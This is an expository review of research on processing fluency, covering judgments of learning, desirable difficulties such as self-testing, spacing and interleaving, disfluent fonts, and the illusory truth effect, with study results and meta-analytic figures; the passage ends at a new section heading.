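# The illusion of fluency: how ease of processing is mistaken for mastery or truth

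## How people judge what they have learned

A student rereads a chapter before an exam, finds it much easier than the first time, and stops studying. That ease may have little to do with how much of the chapter the student could write down next week without the book. Psychologists call the felt ease of perceiving, understanding or recalling something *processing fluency*. A *fluency illusion* is the error of taking that ease as a sign of learning or truth when it comes from something else, such as large print, a polished speaker or an answer left in view. People make this error about facts as well as about their own memory, so a statement they have seen before tends to seem truer than a new one.

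Most experiments on fluency and memory follow one procedure. People study a list of word pairs, such as table–apple, and after each pair they give a *judgment of learning*, an estimate of the chance that they will later recall the second word when they see the first. The experimenter then tests them and compares the estimates with the results. The estimates can be accurate in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely average confidence matches average success. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates the items a person will get right from those they will get wrong. Suppose a student's estimates for twenty pairs average 60%, and the student later recalls twelve of them. Calibration is perfect, but resolution is very poor if those twelve are the pairs the student rated lowest.

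### Inferring memory from cues

*Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) argues that people infer the strength of a memory from whatever cues they have when they make the judgment. This cue-utilization account rejects the more intuitive direct-access view, which holds that people can look inward, see how strong a memory is, and report it.

Koriat sorted the cues people use to judge their learning into three classes. Intrinsic cues are properties of the material, such as whether the two words of a pair are related. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as how often the item appeared, for how long, and what the learner did with it. Mnemonic cues are the learner's own experiences, such as how easy the item was to take in or how quickly it came to mind on an earlier attempt. Koriat calls a judgment theory-based when the learner reasons deliberately from a cue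 ("I saw this one twice, so I'll remember it") and experience-based when the experience of ease produces a feeling of knowing without any reasoning. The two mix, because seeing an item twice also makes it easier to process.

On this account, a judgment of learning is only as accurate as the cue behind it is at predicting later test performance. Ease often predicts it fairly well. Koriat (2008) found that people remember easily learned items better, contrary to the adage "easy come, easy go." Relying on ease is therefore sensible most of the time, but it misleads people when something changes the ease without changing the memory, or the reverse.

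An experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan, which Koriat cites, is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge their learning by directly reading the strength of their memories. Participants studied related word pairs until they had recalled each one correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled each one eight times. They later recalled the unrelated pairs better, yet they had given higher judgments of learning to the related pairs. Koriat's own four experiments gave similar evidence, with repetition and longer viewing raising recall more than they raised people's predictions of it. Practice made his participants underconfident, but it also improved their ability to distinguish the pairs they would recall from those they would not. Koriat attributed this improvement to a shift from judging pairs by how they looked to judging them by the experience of recalling them.

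### Predicting across a delay

Ease during study is also a flawed cue because it is the same whether the test comes in five minutes or in five weeks. Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004), in *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, tested whether people's predictions of what they will recall also ignore the delay. Sixty students at the University of Haifa studied 60 word pairs for four seconds each. Twenty knew the test would come immediately, twenty the next day, and twenty in a week. The screen reminded the two delayed groups of the test date each time they made a prediction.

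| Test | Average prediction | Actual recall | Resolution (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 52% | 53% | .67 |
| After a day | 50% | 29% | .74 |
| After a week | 54% | 18% | .70 |

Students' predictions hardly changed with the delay before the test, though their recall fell sharply. Those who expected an immediate test were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that their predictions closely matched their overall recall, but those who expected a test in a week overestimated their recall by about 36 percentage points. Resolution, which is how well the ratings distinguish recalled pairs from forgotten ones, hardly changed. Gamma, the measure of resolution, runs from −1 to 1. A value of .70 means that, given a recalled pair and a forgotten pair with different ratings, the recalled pair had the higher rating about 85% of the time. The students could therefore tell which pairs they had learned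 best, but did not foresee how few they would remember after a week. Koriat and colleagues note that calibration affects when students stop studying, while resolution affects what they choose to review. A student with good resolution but poor calibration will review the right material but stop too soon.

The researchers began with roughly the idea that ease explains all of this, but their later experiments complicated it. When they described the study to 22 other students and asked each to estimate how many pairs people would recall at all three delays (ten minutes, a day and a week), the estimates fell steeply and came close to the real figures. When learners judged their own pairs with the three delays mixed together in one list, predictions also fell, though only from 67% to 49%. People plainly know about forgetting, but they did not use this knowledge when each person heard of just one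 delay. This was true even of students who had studied nothing and so had no feeling of ease to mislead them. Estimates for an immediate test, a test after a week and a test after a year averaged 35%, 40% and 37%. A cash prize for accuracy did not help, but a change of wording did. Students who had to say how many pairs people would forget, rather than recall, gave higher numbers for longer delays.

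Koriat and colleagues kept the distinction between judgments from experience and judgments from theory, and added that people apply their theory of forgetting only when something reminds them of forgetting. That seems right, and it makes the flat predictions, which ignored the delay, weaker evidence that people were judging by ease specifically. Judging by ease would produce flat predictions, but they can't be attributed to ease alone because people who judged from a written description also ignored the delay.

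### When the answer is in view

Learners see the question and the answer together while studying, but only the question when tested. Koriat and Bjork (2005) used the term *foresight bias* for the overestimate that results when people predict their recall of an answer while looking at it, in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*.

Koriat and Bjork use the pair *cats–kittens* as an example. When people see *kittens* and say the first word that comes to mind, 72% say *cats*, but only 2% of those who see *cats* say *kittens*. Learners don't notice this asymmetry while both words are on the screen, because the words are equally related in either order. At the test, however, a learner who sees *cats* alone will think of other things before *kittens*. Koriat and Bjork therefore expected learners to overestimate how well they would remember pairs in the backward order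 (*cats–kittens*) but not in the forward order (*kittens–cats*).

Twenty students studied a list containing both forward and backward word pairs. They predicted they would recall 78.1% of the forward pairs and recalled 78.8%. For the backward pairs, they predicted 75.7% and recalled 60.3%. Reversing the order lowered recall by more than 18 points but lowered predictions by only about two, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A further experiment used pairs like bed–night (in Hebrew), where neither word normally brings the other to mind but the two look related side by side. Learners overestimated their recall of those pairs as well.

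Koriat and Bjork stress that most judgments of learning are not overconfident. In their first experiment, students predicted they would recall 61% of the whole list and recalled 58%, and they underestimated their recall of the most strongly associated pairs. Seeing the answer inflates confidence only when it brings out a connection that the question alone would not suggest. But the lack of general overconfidence applies to tests taken within minutes. The Haifa students who waited a week for their test were overconfident across the list as a whole, and an exam is usually more like their situation.

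### The polished lecturer

*The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022) describes a 2013 experiment by Shana Carpenter and three colleagues that was closer to classroom learning than studying word pairs. Students watched one of two videos of the same lecture. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked into the camera and spoke clearly and confidently. In the other, she hunched over a podium, stared at her notes and paused awkwardly. Students who saw the fluent version believed they had learned more and rated her as a better teacher, but the two groups did equally well on the test.

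The original result, that a fluent lecture makes students feel they have learned more without improving their scores, has held up reasonably well. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, used a 22-minute lecture and tested students immediately, after ten minutes or after a day. Scores did not consistently differ between the fluent and halting versions. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues also found higher confidence without better learning. Witherby and Carpenter then moved the 22-minute lecture online, where they suspected a dull speaker might harm learning because students at home can turn to something else. In their first experiment, 112 students heard the same script on signal detection theory, delivered either smoothly or with stumbles and "um"s, and then took a 20-question test. The smooth version made students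 feel they had learned more but did not change their scores. A second experiment added poor picture quality, which affected neither students' sense of learning nor their scores.

Witherby and Carpenter list one exception, a study by Wilford and colleagues, so delivery may sometimes affect learning. Evidence from real courses is thinner. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor*, a 2016 study, found that correlation but cannot show what causes it. Students who are learning a lot may well find their lecturer easier to follow.

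### Ease or belief?

The two lecturers differed in voice, pace and posture, and Witherby and Carpenter acknowledge that nobody can say which of these differences influenced the students' judgments. It is also unclear whether a feeling of ease played a part, since the students may simply have believed that confident people teach well. Most of the debate over whether feelings of ease or beliefs shape such judgments has relied on a much simpler manipulation, the size of print.

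In 2008, Rhodes and Castel showed people single words in 18-point or 48-point type. People gave higher judgments of learning to the large words but recalled both sizes equally well. The natural explanation was that large words are easier to read, and people mistook that ease for learning. The rival explanation is that people believe large print is memorable or marks what is important, and base their judgments on that belief rather than on any feeling of ease.

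Chang and Brainerd (2022), in *Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory*, pooled about a hundred experiments on the effect of print size. They report *effect sizes* (g), which measure the difference between two conditions in standard deviations so that studies using different scales can be compared. Large print raised judgments of learning by g = 0.38 and memory by g = 0.05. People are therefore right that large print helps, but they exaggerate a benefit that is close to zero.

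Two of Chang and Brainerd's comparisons favour belief over ease of reading as the explanation. At normal screen distance, print is comfortable to read between roughly 17 and 161 points and harder to read above that range. The effect was largest above that range (g = 0.65), apparently because the gap between the two sizes was also largest there, whereas such large words should have lost their advantage if ease drove the judgments. In the other comparison, the effect vanished (g = 0.02) when experimenters told people that large print is harder to remember or to process, but it was the usual 0.39 when people heard nothing about print size. The figure of 0.02 rests on only six effects, though, and Chang and Brainerd concede that participants may have been giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted.

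Researchers who think ease of processing influences judgments of learning argue that studies finding no difference in ease between large and small words measured it badly. Those studies timed how fast people decide whether a string of letters is a word, or how long they choose to study it. Yang and colleagues object that deciding whether something is a word depends on its meaning as well as on seeing it, and that the two measures do not agree with each other. They prefer an identification task, in which a word flashes between masking symbols for longer and longer until the person recognizes it. *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically Through Beliefs* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used this task with Chinese words. Participants recognized 70-point words in 1.43 seconds and 9-point words in 1.75 seconds, and their recognition speed accounted for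 part of the effect of print size on their judgments of learning.

It was a small part, 6% in one experiment and 18% in another, compared with 15% and 21% in earlier work by Yang's group. Even on the measure that the defenders chose, something else accounts for most of the effect. Their better argument comes from a different experiment, in which Wang and colleagues told students that neither ease nor print size affects memory. Of the 67 students with usable data, 37 said afterwards that they still believed this. Yet those 37 rated words in large print 47.8 on average and words in small print 43.6. If they reported their beliefs correctly, the gap can't be explained by a belief that ease or print size affects memory.

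Other attempts at correction fit this picture. In *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026) showed people their own predictions next to their results, word by word, and in two of the four experiments also explained the illusion to them. Neither measure eliminated the illusion. The print-size effect did shrink with practice in three of the experiments, but it shrank just as much for people who got no feedback. So telling people that size is irrelevant tends to leave some of the effect, while telling them that large print is *worse* brings it to about zero. One would expect that pattern if a feeling of ease raised judgments and the new belief lowered them. Wang and colleagues conclude that ease affects judgments both directly and through beliefs about ease. This seems the most defensible reading at present, with belief probably having the larger effect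 for print.

It is unclear how much these effects matter to a student with a textbook. In the few experiments where each person saw only one size of print, Chang and Brainerd found no effect on judgments (g = −0.04), and with whole sentences the effect was too small to be reliable. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) calls the idea that such contrived effects spoil real studying "unfounded and unlikely", and recommends work on realistic differences like those between lecturers. A biased judgment also need not lead to a bad decision. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (Schulz, Bröder and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which the features of words that sway judgments of learning had weaker and more varied effects on which words people chose to study again.

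### Judging later, from the question alone

Nelson and Dunlosky reported in 1991 that people judge their learning far more accurately when they wait some time after studying a pair of words and then see only the first word, not the answer. Koriat and Bjork, who review this work, note that waiting doesn't bring this improvement if the whole pair is on the screen. They also note that people consistently give higher judgments of learning when they see the whole pair than when they see the first word alone.

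Nelson and Dunlosky's explanation is that the delayed judgment resembles the test. Immediately after study, the answer is still in short-term memory, so it comes to mind whether or not it will last. After a delay, the learner has only the cue and must retrieve the answer from long-term memory, and whether this succeeds is a good predictor of later recall. The learner still judges by ease, but now by how easy the answer is to recall rather than to read. For the student with the chapter, this means closing the book, doing something else for a while, and then trying to answer a question about the chapter before deciding whether to stop studying.

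The advantage of delaying judgments is among the most robust findings in the field, according to Chang and Brainerd, who also found a weaker print-size effect in delayed judgments (g = 0.18, from six effects) than in immediate ones (g = 0.40). In the three experiments of *Metamemory Cues and Monitoring Accuracy*, college students studied lists of items grouped into categories and judged them either immediately or after at least 30 seconds. Waiting helped when students judged what they knew at that moment, but made no difference when they judged what they would remember later.

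## Why some difficult ways of studying teach more, and others do not

Closing the book and trying to recall an answer shows students what they know. It also strengthens the memory, usually more than rereading does, although it feels less productive. In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term *desirable difficulty* for a condition that makes study slower or more error-prone but improves later recall or transfer (using knowledge on new problems). The usual examples are testing oneself, spacing out study sessions, mixing topics and varying the conditions of practice.

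### Performance and learning

*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) separates performance, which is what a person can do during study, from learning, which only a later test can reveal. A way of studying can improve one while reducing the other. A pupil who solves twenty problems of one type in a row soon solves them quickly, partly because each one needs the method the pupil has just used, which is rarely the case in an exam.

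Bjork and Bjork explain the gap by proposing that every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well learned something is and how richly it connects to other memories. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, given the cues at hand. *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* gives three examples. An address where someone has lived for years is high in both strengths. The address of a shop first visited this morning is easy to recall today but has almost no storage strength. The name of a childhood best friend may be well stored yet hard to recall.

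In this theory, storage strength never falls, but retrieval strength falls as time passes and surroundings change. Restudying or recalling something raises both, and recalling raises them more. The easier an item is to retrieve, the less storage strength it gains. Rereading a chapter therefore feels most fluent and helps least straight after the first reading, when most of it is still easy to recall. A student gains more by rereading it after starting to forget it.

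Researchers cannot observe storage strength directly. They infer it from how slowly people forget or how quickly they relearn, so explaining good recall by high storage strength can be circular. Some findings also have rival explanations. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) lists several for the benefit of spacing, including that people pay less attention to something they have just seen.

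### When a difficulty is desirable

The Bjorks stress that most difficulties do not help learning. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it and if doing so uses the mental processes that later recall or understanding will need. For example, asking students to produce a formula from memory helps those who have learned enough to have a chance of succeeding, but it only hinders a beginner who never understood the formula.

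One objection to the idea of desirable difficulties is that no result could count against it if researchers decide which difficulties were desirable after seeing the test scores. Bjork and Bjork accept that researchers need to identify desirable difficulties in advance, and they endorse three criteria that Hodges and Lohse proposed for learning physical skills: the difficulty should be relevant to the task, new to the learner and solvable. A teacher can check beforehand whether a problem is solvable. Relevance is more open to argument, and the history of hard-to-read fonts, below, suggests that researchers can misjudge it.

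### Rereading and self-testing

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared rereading with self-testing on short prose passages. In their second experiment, students had four five-minute periods. One group read the passage in all four. The second group read it in three and used the last to write down whatever they could recall. The third group read it in the first period and recalled it in the other three, without feedback. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week.

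| Study periods | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week | Predicted memory (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Three reading, one recalling | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| One reading, three recalling | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

The students were asked to predict how much they would remember after a week. Their predictions matched the order of the groups' results after five minutes, but the order after a week was the reverse. Those who only read got through the passage about 14 times, compared with three or four times for those who mostly recalled it. Rereading also had one advantage in this comparison, because readers saw the whole text again while students recalling it revisited only the roughly 70% they could remember.

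The advantage of self-testing has replicated well. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, pooled 159 comparisons, mostly from laboratories, and found an average benefit of g = 0.50. A 2021 meta-analysis of classroom quizzes found nearly the same benefit. But classroom quizzes may also motivate students to study and expose them to the material again, so recall itself may not account for the whole benefit.

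Other applied evidence is weaker. *Systematic review of distributed practice and retrieval practice in health professions education* found a significant benefit from self-testing, spacing or both in 43 of 63 experiments, but this count does not measure the size of the benefit. *A Systematic Review of Spaced Repetition, Retrieval Practice, and Academic Performance* covers 21 studies of medical students, only three of which reported allocating students at random. Feedback seems to matter too. Hendrick (2026), in *The Monthly Dispatch*, a newsletter on learning research, describes three experiments with Chinese trainee teachers preparing for a real exam. Testing without feedback did little. Restudy and testing with feedback gave similar gains at first, but only testing with feedback reliably improved scores in the real exam days later.

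### Spacing

Spacing means spreading a fixed amount of study of the same material over several sessions instead of doing it all at once. Psychologists have studied it for almost 150 years, mostly with word lists and gaps that would not occur in a school timetable. Mawson and Kang therefore restricted their meta-analysis to classrooms, material from the curriculum and gaps of at least a day. From more than 3,000 articles they kept 22 reports with 31 comparisons, and found an average benefit of d = 0.54 (d is nearly the same measure as g). An earlier review that combined laboratory and classroom studies had found 0.85.

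The results behind that average varied widely. About 92% of the variance between them reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and the estimate for reading was slightly negative. Primary schools had the most results favouring a single session. Smaller studies also tended to report larger benefits, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Mawson and Kang think this unlikely because many of the results they found were not significant, but other null results could still have gone unpublished. In several studies the spaced group also had its last session closer to the test, but excluding those studies lowered the average only to 0.51. No study tested students more than 42 days after their last session, so the review cannot show how much a class retains a year later.

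*Single-paper meta-analyses of the effects of spaced retrieval practice* (Bego, Lyle and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from one of the largest applied tests of spacing. The researchers put practice questions into the fortnightly quizzes of nine introductory university courses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Questions on a topic came either all in one quiz or spread over several. Spacing significantly raised scores on the end-of-course test in only two courses, calculus for engineers and chemistry for health professionals. The benefit across all nine was significant, at about two to three percentage points according to Hendrick's newsletter (March 2026), but not when calculus was excluded. Earlier work on such quizzes had found that students did worse on practice questions that were spaced than on those grouped in one quiz. Spacing therefore made practice harder,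 but in most of these courses it did not clearly raise final test scores.

Spacing may work better in mathematics than in most subjects. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a robust small to medium benefit in mathematics. The benefit may also depend on whether students practise exactly what they will be tested on. *Spacing works best when the same knowledge is repeatedly practiced* (Carvalho, Cao and colleagues) reports a trial with 1,050 pupils in 52 school classrooms, in which spacing helped pupils retain what they had practised but mostly did not help them transfer it. The evidence for spacing is therefore strong for remembering specific material but much less settled for applying it.

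### Mixing examples, and why people prefer them grouped

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, asked people to learn the styles of twelve landscape painters from six paintings each. Participants saw the paintings grouped by artist for half of the painters and mixed with other artists' work for the rest. On a later test with new paintings, they were much better at identifying the artists whose work had been mixed (d = 0.99), yet most said afterwards that grouping had helped them more.

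Yan, Bjork and Bjork (2016), in *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions*, tried to find out why people continue to prefer grouped study. One reason seems to be how learning feels during study. Students rated how likely they were to recognize a new work by an artist. After three paintings, they averaged 62 out of 100 for artists whose works were shown together and 52 for artists whose works were mixed with others'. By the sixth painting, the gap had shrunk to 71 against 68. In a companion experiment, people who made the rating after they had finished studying, while looking at a new painting by each artist, gave the mixed artists higher ratings. But 72% of the participants in the two experiments still said that grouping worked better.

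Participants did not connect their success with the schedule. When unsure about a grouped artist, they tended to misremember that artist as mixed, apparently assuming that anything hard must have come from the harder schedule. Telling people their scores did not remove the bias. Of the 45 who had done better with mixed artists, 20 said those artists were simply easier and only 16 credited the schedule, compared with 12 of the 20 who had done better with grouped artists.

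Yan and colleagues next told participants that 90% of people learn better from mixing. In one experiment, 78% of those who heard this figure, with or without a warning that ease can mislead, still judged grouping at least as good for themselves. Even a full explanation of why mixing works persuaded only about half of participants. The researchers conclude that people are eager to think themselves exceptional as learners. Their data suggest a more charitable reading, though, because when they gave people their scores, only 45 of 75 had done better with mixing. One short test can be unreliable, and many participants who doubted the 90% figure may have had results that seemed to contradict it. A majority accepted that mixing was better for them only when the researchers split the two schedules into separate phases, so that people could see which one had produced which score, and also explained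 the result.

How much of the preference for grouping comes from ease is unclear. People hold it before they have studied anything. When McCabe described the painting experiment to undergraduates in 2011, fewer than 7% predicted that mixing would work better. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that ratings made during study could reflect this belief as well as a feeling of ease, the same problem that complicates research on print size. But the ratings reversed at the end of study, which suggests that experience plays some part, since a fixed belief in grouping would not have changed them.

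How well mixing works depends on the material. *Similarity Matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) found an average benefit of g = 0.42 across studies, with a larger benefit for paintings (0.67), a smaller one for mathematics (0.34) and a disadvantage for learning words (−0.39). Mixing seems to help when learners have to tell similar things apart, because seeing them side by side shows how they differ. Pupils often have to do this in school mathematics, where they must work out which method a problem needs. Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues (2020), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, assigned 54 seventh-grade classes to mixed or grouped worksheets for several months. On an unannounced test a month later, the mixed classes scored 61% and the grouped classes 38%. Mixing also spaces out practice of each type of problem, so spacing probably accounts for some of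 the gain.

### A class that felt less instructive

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, found a similar mismatch in an introductory physics course at Harvard. For the first topic, one group of students attended a polished lecture while the other attended an active class, where they worked on problems in small teams before the instructor explained the solution. The groups swapped formats for the second topic. Both formats covered the same content with the same handouts. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active class, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower.

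Carpenter's experiments changed how students felt about a lecture without changing what they learned. In the experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, students rated the active class lower but learned more from it, so a department that chose teaching methods by student ratings would have picked the worse one. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the low ratings partly to the effort the active class required, which students took as a sign of poor learning. But students took the test at the end of each session, so the experiment shows better immediate understanding, not how long the advantage lasts. The formats also differed in many ways besides difficulty, including the chance to talk to classmates.

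### Hard-to-read fonts

If effort helps learning, schools might improve it cheaply by using fonts that are harder to read. *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)* (Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan, 2011) reports two tests of this idea. In the first, 28 adults had 90 seconds to learn the features of invented alien species, printed either in clear black type or in a smaller grey font. Fifteen minutes later, those given the grey font recalled 87% of the features, while those given the black type recalled 73%. In the second, the researchers changed the fonts of real teaching materials for 222 high-school students, and those given the harder fonts did better in their exams. The proposed explanation was that difficulty shifts people from quick, intuitive thinking to slower analysis.

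Later experiments mostly failed to find the benefit. *Fortune is Fickle* (Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede, 2016) reported three close replications of the alien experiment, none of which found it. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) examined a related claim, that hard-to-read fonts help people solve problems whose obvious answer is wrong. It pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. This undermines the explanation as well as the result, because if hard-to-read fonts made people think more analytically, people should have solved more of these problems.

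*Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined 25 articles with 3,135 participants. Hard-to-read text had almost no average effect on recall (d = −0.01) or transfer (d = 0.03), but it lowered readers' judgments of how well they had learned (d = −0.43) and lengthened their study time (d = 0.52).

In 2021 a group that included researchers whose experiments were in that meta-analysis rechecked it and found serious mistakes. The meta-analysis had reversed two results. One of Rummer's experiments appeared as favouring hard fonts, and a study by Weissgerber and Reinhard that found a clear benefit after two weeks appeared as evidence against hard fonts. The critics could not reproduce some other figures, including an effect of −0.64 that they calculated as −0.14. They also found studies in the wrong categories.

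The null result for transfer still holds, with the critics' estimates ranging from −0.03 to 0.09 under various reasonable choices of data and method. They did not recalculate the effects on recall, judgments of learning or study time, though they suspect that the average for recall is near zero because the two reversed results pulled in opposite directions. The least secure conclusion is that it makes no difference who is learning or what they are reading, since that depends on the categories used.

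A newer study suggests that the type of material may matter after all. *Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* (Beege, Mengelkamp and Nebel, 2026) reports two experiments, with 76 and 74 students, in which biology materials were made harder to read by repeated printing and scanning. This had no general effect on learning. Students remembered more from the degraded version when the material had a simple structure, but not when it was complex. The evidence for this benefit is weak. Each group had about twenty students, and both comparisons only just reached significance (p = .043 and .045). Students with the simple but degraded material also studied it for 27% longer in one experiment and 48% longer in the other, which alone might explain why they remembered more.

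The poor print also didn't make students better judges of their own learning. In the first experiment, those who read the simple, degraded text expected to answer about a third of the questions correctly but got about two thirds right. A hard-to-read font can lower everyone's confidence, which helps only students who were overconfident.

The Bjorks' second condition, that a difficulty must prompt useful mental work, plausibly explains why self-testing helps people learn and hard-to-read fonts do not. Working out a smudged word gives readers practice at reading smudged words, but it doesn't connect the word any better to anything else. Recalling a passage practises what a later test requires, and telling two painters apart practises the comparison needed for a new painting. However, the researchers who proposed hard-to-read fonts also believed they were prompting useful mental work, so the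 condition is much easier to apply after the results are known.

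## Why statements that are easy to process seem truer

People tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, although repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. Most attribute it to processing fluency, the same feeling of ease that misleads students about what they have learned.

### The basic experiment

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. In three sessions, they asked people to rate the truth of plausible but obscure statements. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were repeats and half were new. People rated the repeated statements as truer with each session, whether or not they were true (Hassan and Barber,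 2021, *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*).

Most later studies begin with a task other than rating truth. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) selected 128 trivia statements, half of them true, that a separate group could not confidently call true or false. British participants first sorted 64 of the statements by topic. They then rated a mixture of repeated and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) on four occasions, with different statements each time. The researchers analysed data from 567 people.

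| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Henderson and colleagues found that the effect of one earlier reading was still detectable after a month but had shrunk by about four fifths. A 2010 meta-analysis found no decline, but it mostly compared studies that used different materials and tasks. Henderson and colleagues' result is more convincing because they followed the same people throughout.

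About 85% of their participants gave repeated statements higher ratings overall. Some of the rest may have departed from this pattern only by chance, but Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (*The truth revisited*, 2020) examined eight data sets and found a minority who reliably trust repeated statements less.

Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but each further repetition adds less. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later to rate how true the statements were. Ratings kept rising with the number of repetitions, but the largest increase came from seeing a statement a second time.

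### How large is the effect?

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated that encountering a statement once before the test raised belief in it by g = 0.37, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The effect was 0.41 for standard statements, mostly trivia, and 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because researchers often chose headlines without checking that their truth was uncertain. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 and in false ones by 0.33, a difference too small to be reliable.

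The figure of 0.37 is best treated as rough. Small studies with null or negative results seem to be missing from the literature, and the correction for this works less well when results vary as much as these do. Ye and colleagues judged only 43 of the 182 studies to be at low risk of bias. Most of the others raised concerns because the researchers had not preregistered them by publicly committing to hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The meta-analysis was not preregistered either.

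Many papers also left out numbers that a meta-analysis needs. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, gave up a planned meta-analysis for this reason, arguing that filling the gaps would require overly strong assumptions. Ye and colleagues estimated the missing standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effects. When they tried extreme values instead, the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, which partly answers the objection.

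We can be much more confident that the effect exists than about how large it is. *The Trajectory of Truth* found it at all four delays. The paper was a Registered Report, meaning that the journal reviewed and accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected the data, so a disappointing result could not have prevented publication.

### Judging truth at first sight

How much repetition makes a statement seem truer depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter it. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect was 0.47 when people had read passively and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was. When they had judged its truth, the effect was 0.10, which is not reliably different from zero. One explanation is that judging truth prompts people to recall what they already know. Another is that people remember their first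 answer and repeat it.

This protection seems to wear off after about two days. Hasher's participants had judged every statement for truth when they first encountered it and still showed the effect, but their sessions were two weeks apart, as De keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) note.

In the meta-analysis, general warnings that some of the statements were false made no reliable difference. Telling people that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that they rated repeated statements as less true than new ones (g = −0.18). Telling people afterwards which statements were false seemed to work especially well, while simply labelling them false seemed to do little, but these comparisons rest on a handful of results each. *"Questioning" the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which the effect shrank,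 but did not disappear, when people first met the information as a question.

### Ease or coherence?

According to the fluency account, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two often go together in everyday life. If the link is learned, people should be able to unlearn it. In experiments where most of the easy statements were false, people began to rate easy statements as *less* true.

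In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught people to associate ease with falsehood, using either repetition or strong colour contrast to make statements easy to process. The association was harder to teach with repetition, and people who had learned it from colour contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. If people were responding to a single feeling of ease, whatever its source, the association should have carried over. Repetition therefore seems to affect judgments of truth in a way that colour contrast does not.

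One possible explanation is the referential account, proposed by Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom. It holds that people judge a statement's truth by whether its parts have counterparts in memory and whether those counterparts fit together. For example, most people already link "student" with "teacher" in memory, but not "sailor" with "secretary". Someone who reads the false statement that the capybara is the largest marsupial forms a link between capybaras and marsupials. On a second reading, the statement seems truer because it matches that link, even though the link came from the first reading.

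The two accounts overlap because well-connected ideas are also easier to process, so it is hard to find evidence that separates them. Hassan and Barber treat ease as a result of coherence. Ye and colleagues found that repeating a statement in different words raised its judged truth at least as much as repeating it exactly, though only 16 of their results involved rewording. This suggests that the effect does not depend on recognizing the exact wording, but it could fit either account, since a familiar meaning could be both easier to grasp and better connected.

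The effect's decline over a month fits the fluency account, since ease should fade with time after the first reading. The decline is harder to reconcile with one addition to that account, the idea that people discount ease when they can see where it came from. Participants should have been most aware of the repetition when tested immediately, yet the effect was largest then.

Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used response times to divide the effect into parts. Their model treats a true-or-false decision as evidence building up to a threshold. It separates the time people need to read and respond, the speed at which evidence builds up, and any initial leaning towards one answer. When statements were repeated, people took them in faster, gathered evidence for "true" faster and leaned towards "true" from the start.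 In a second experiment, people read questions, some of which they had seen before, and then judged a one-word answer to each. They read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true", but evidence did not build up any faster once the answer appeared. Part of the effect may therefore be a tendency to say "true" to anything familiar.

### Ease without repetition

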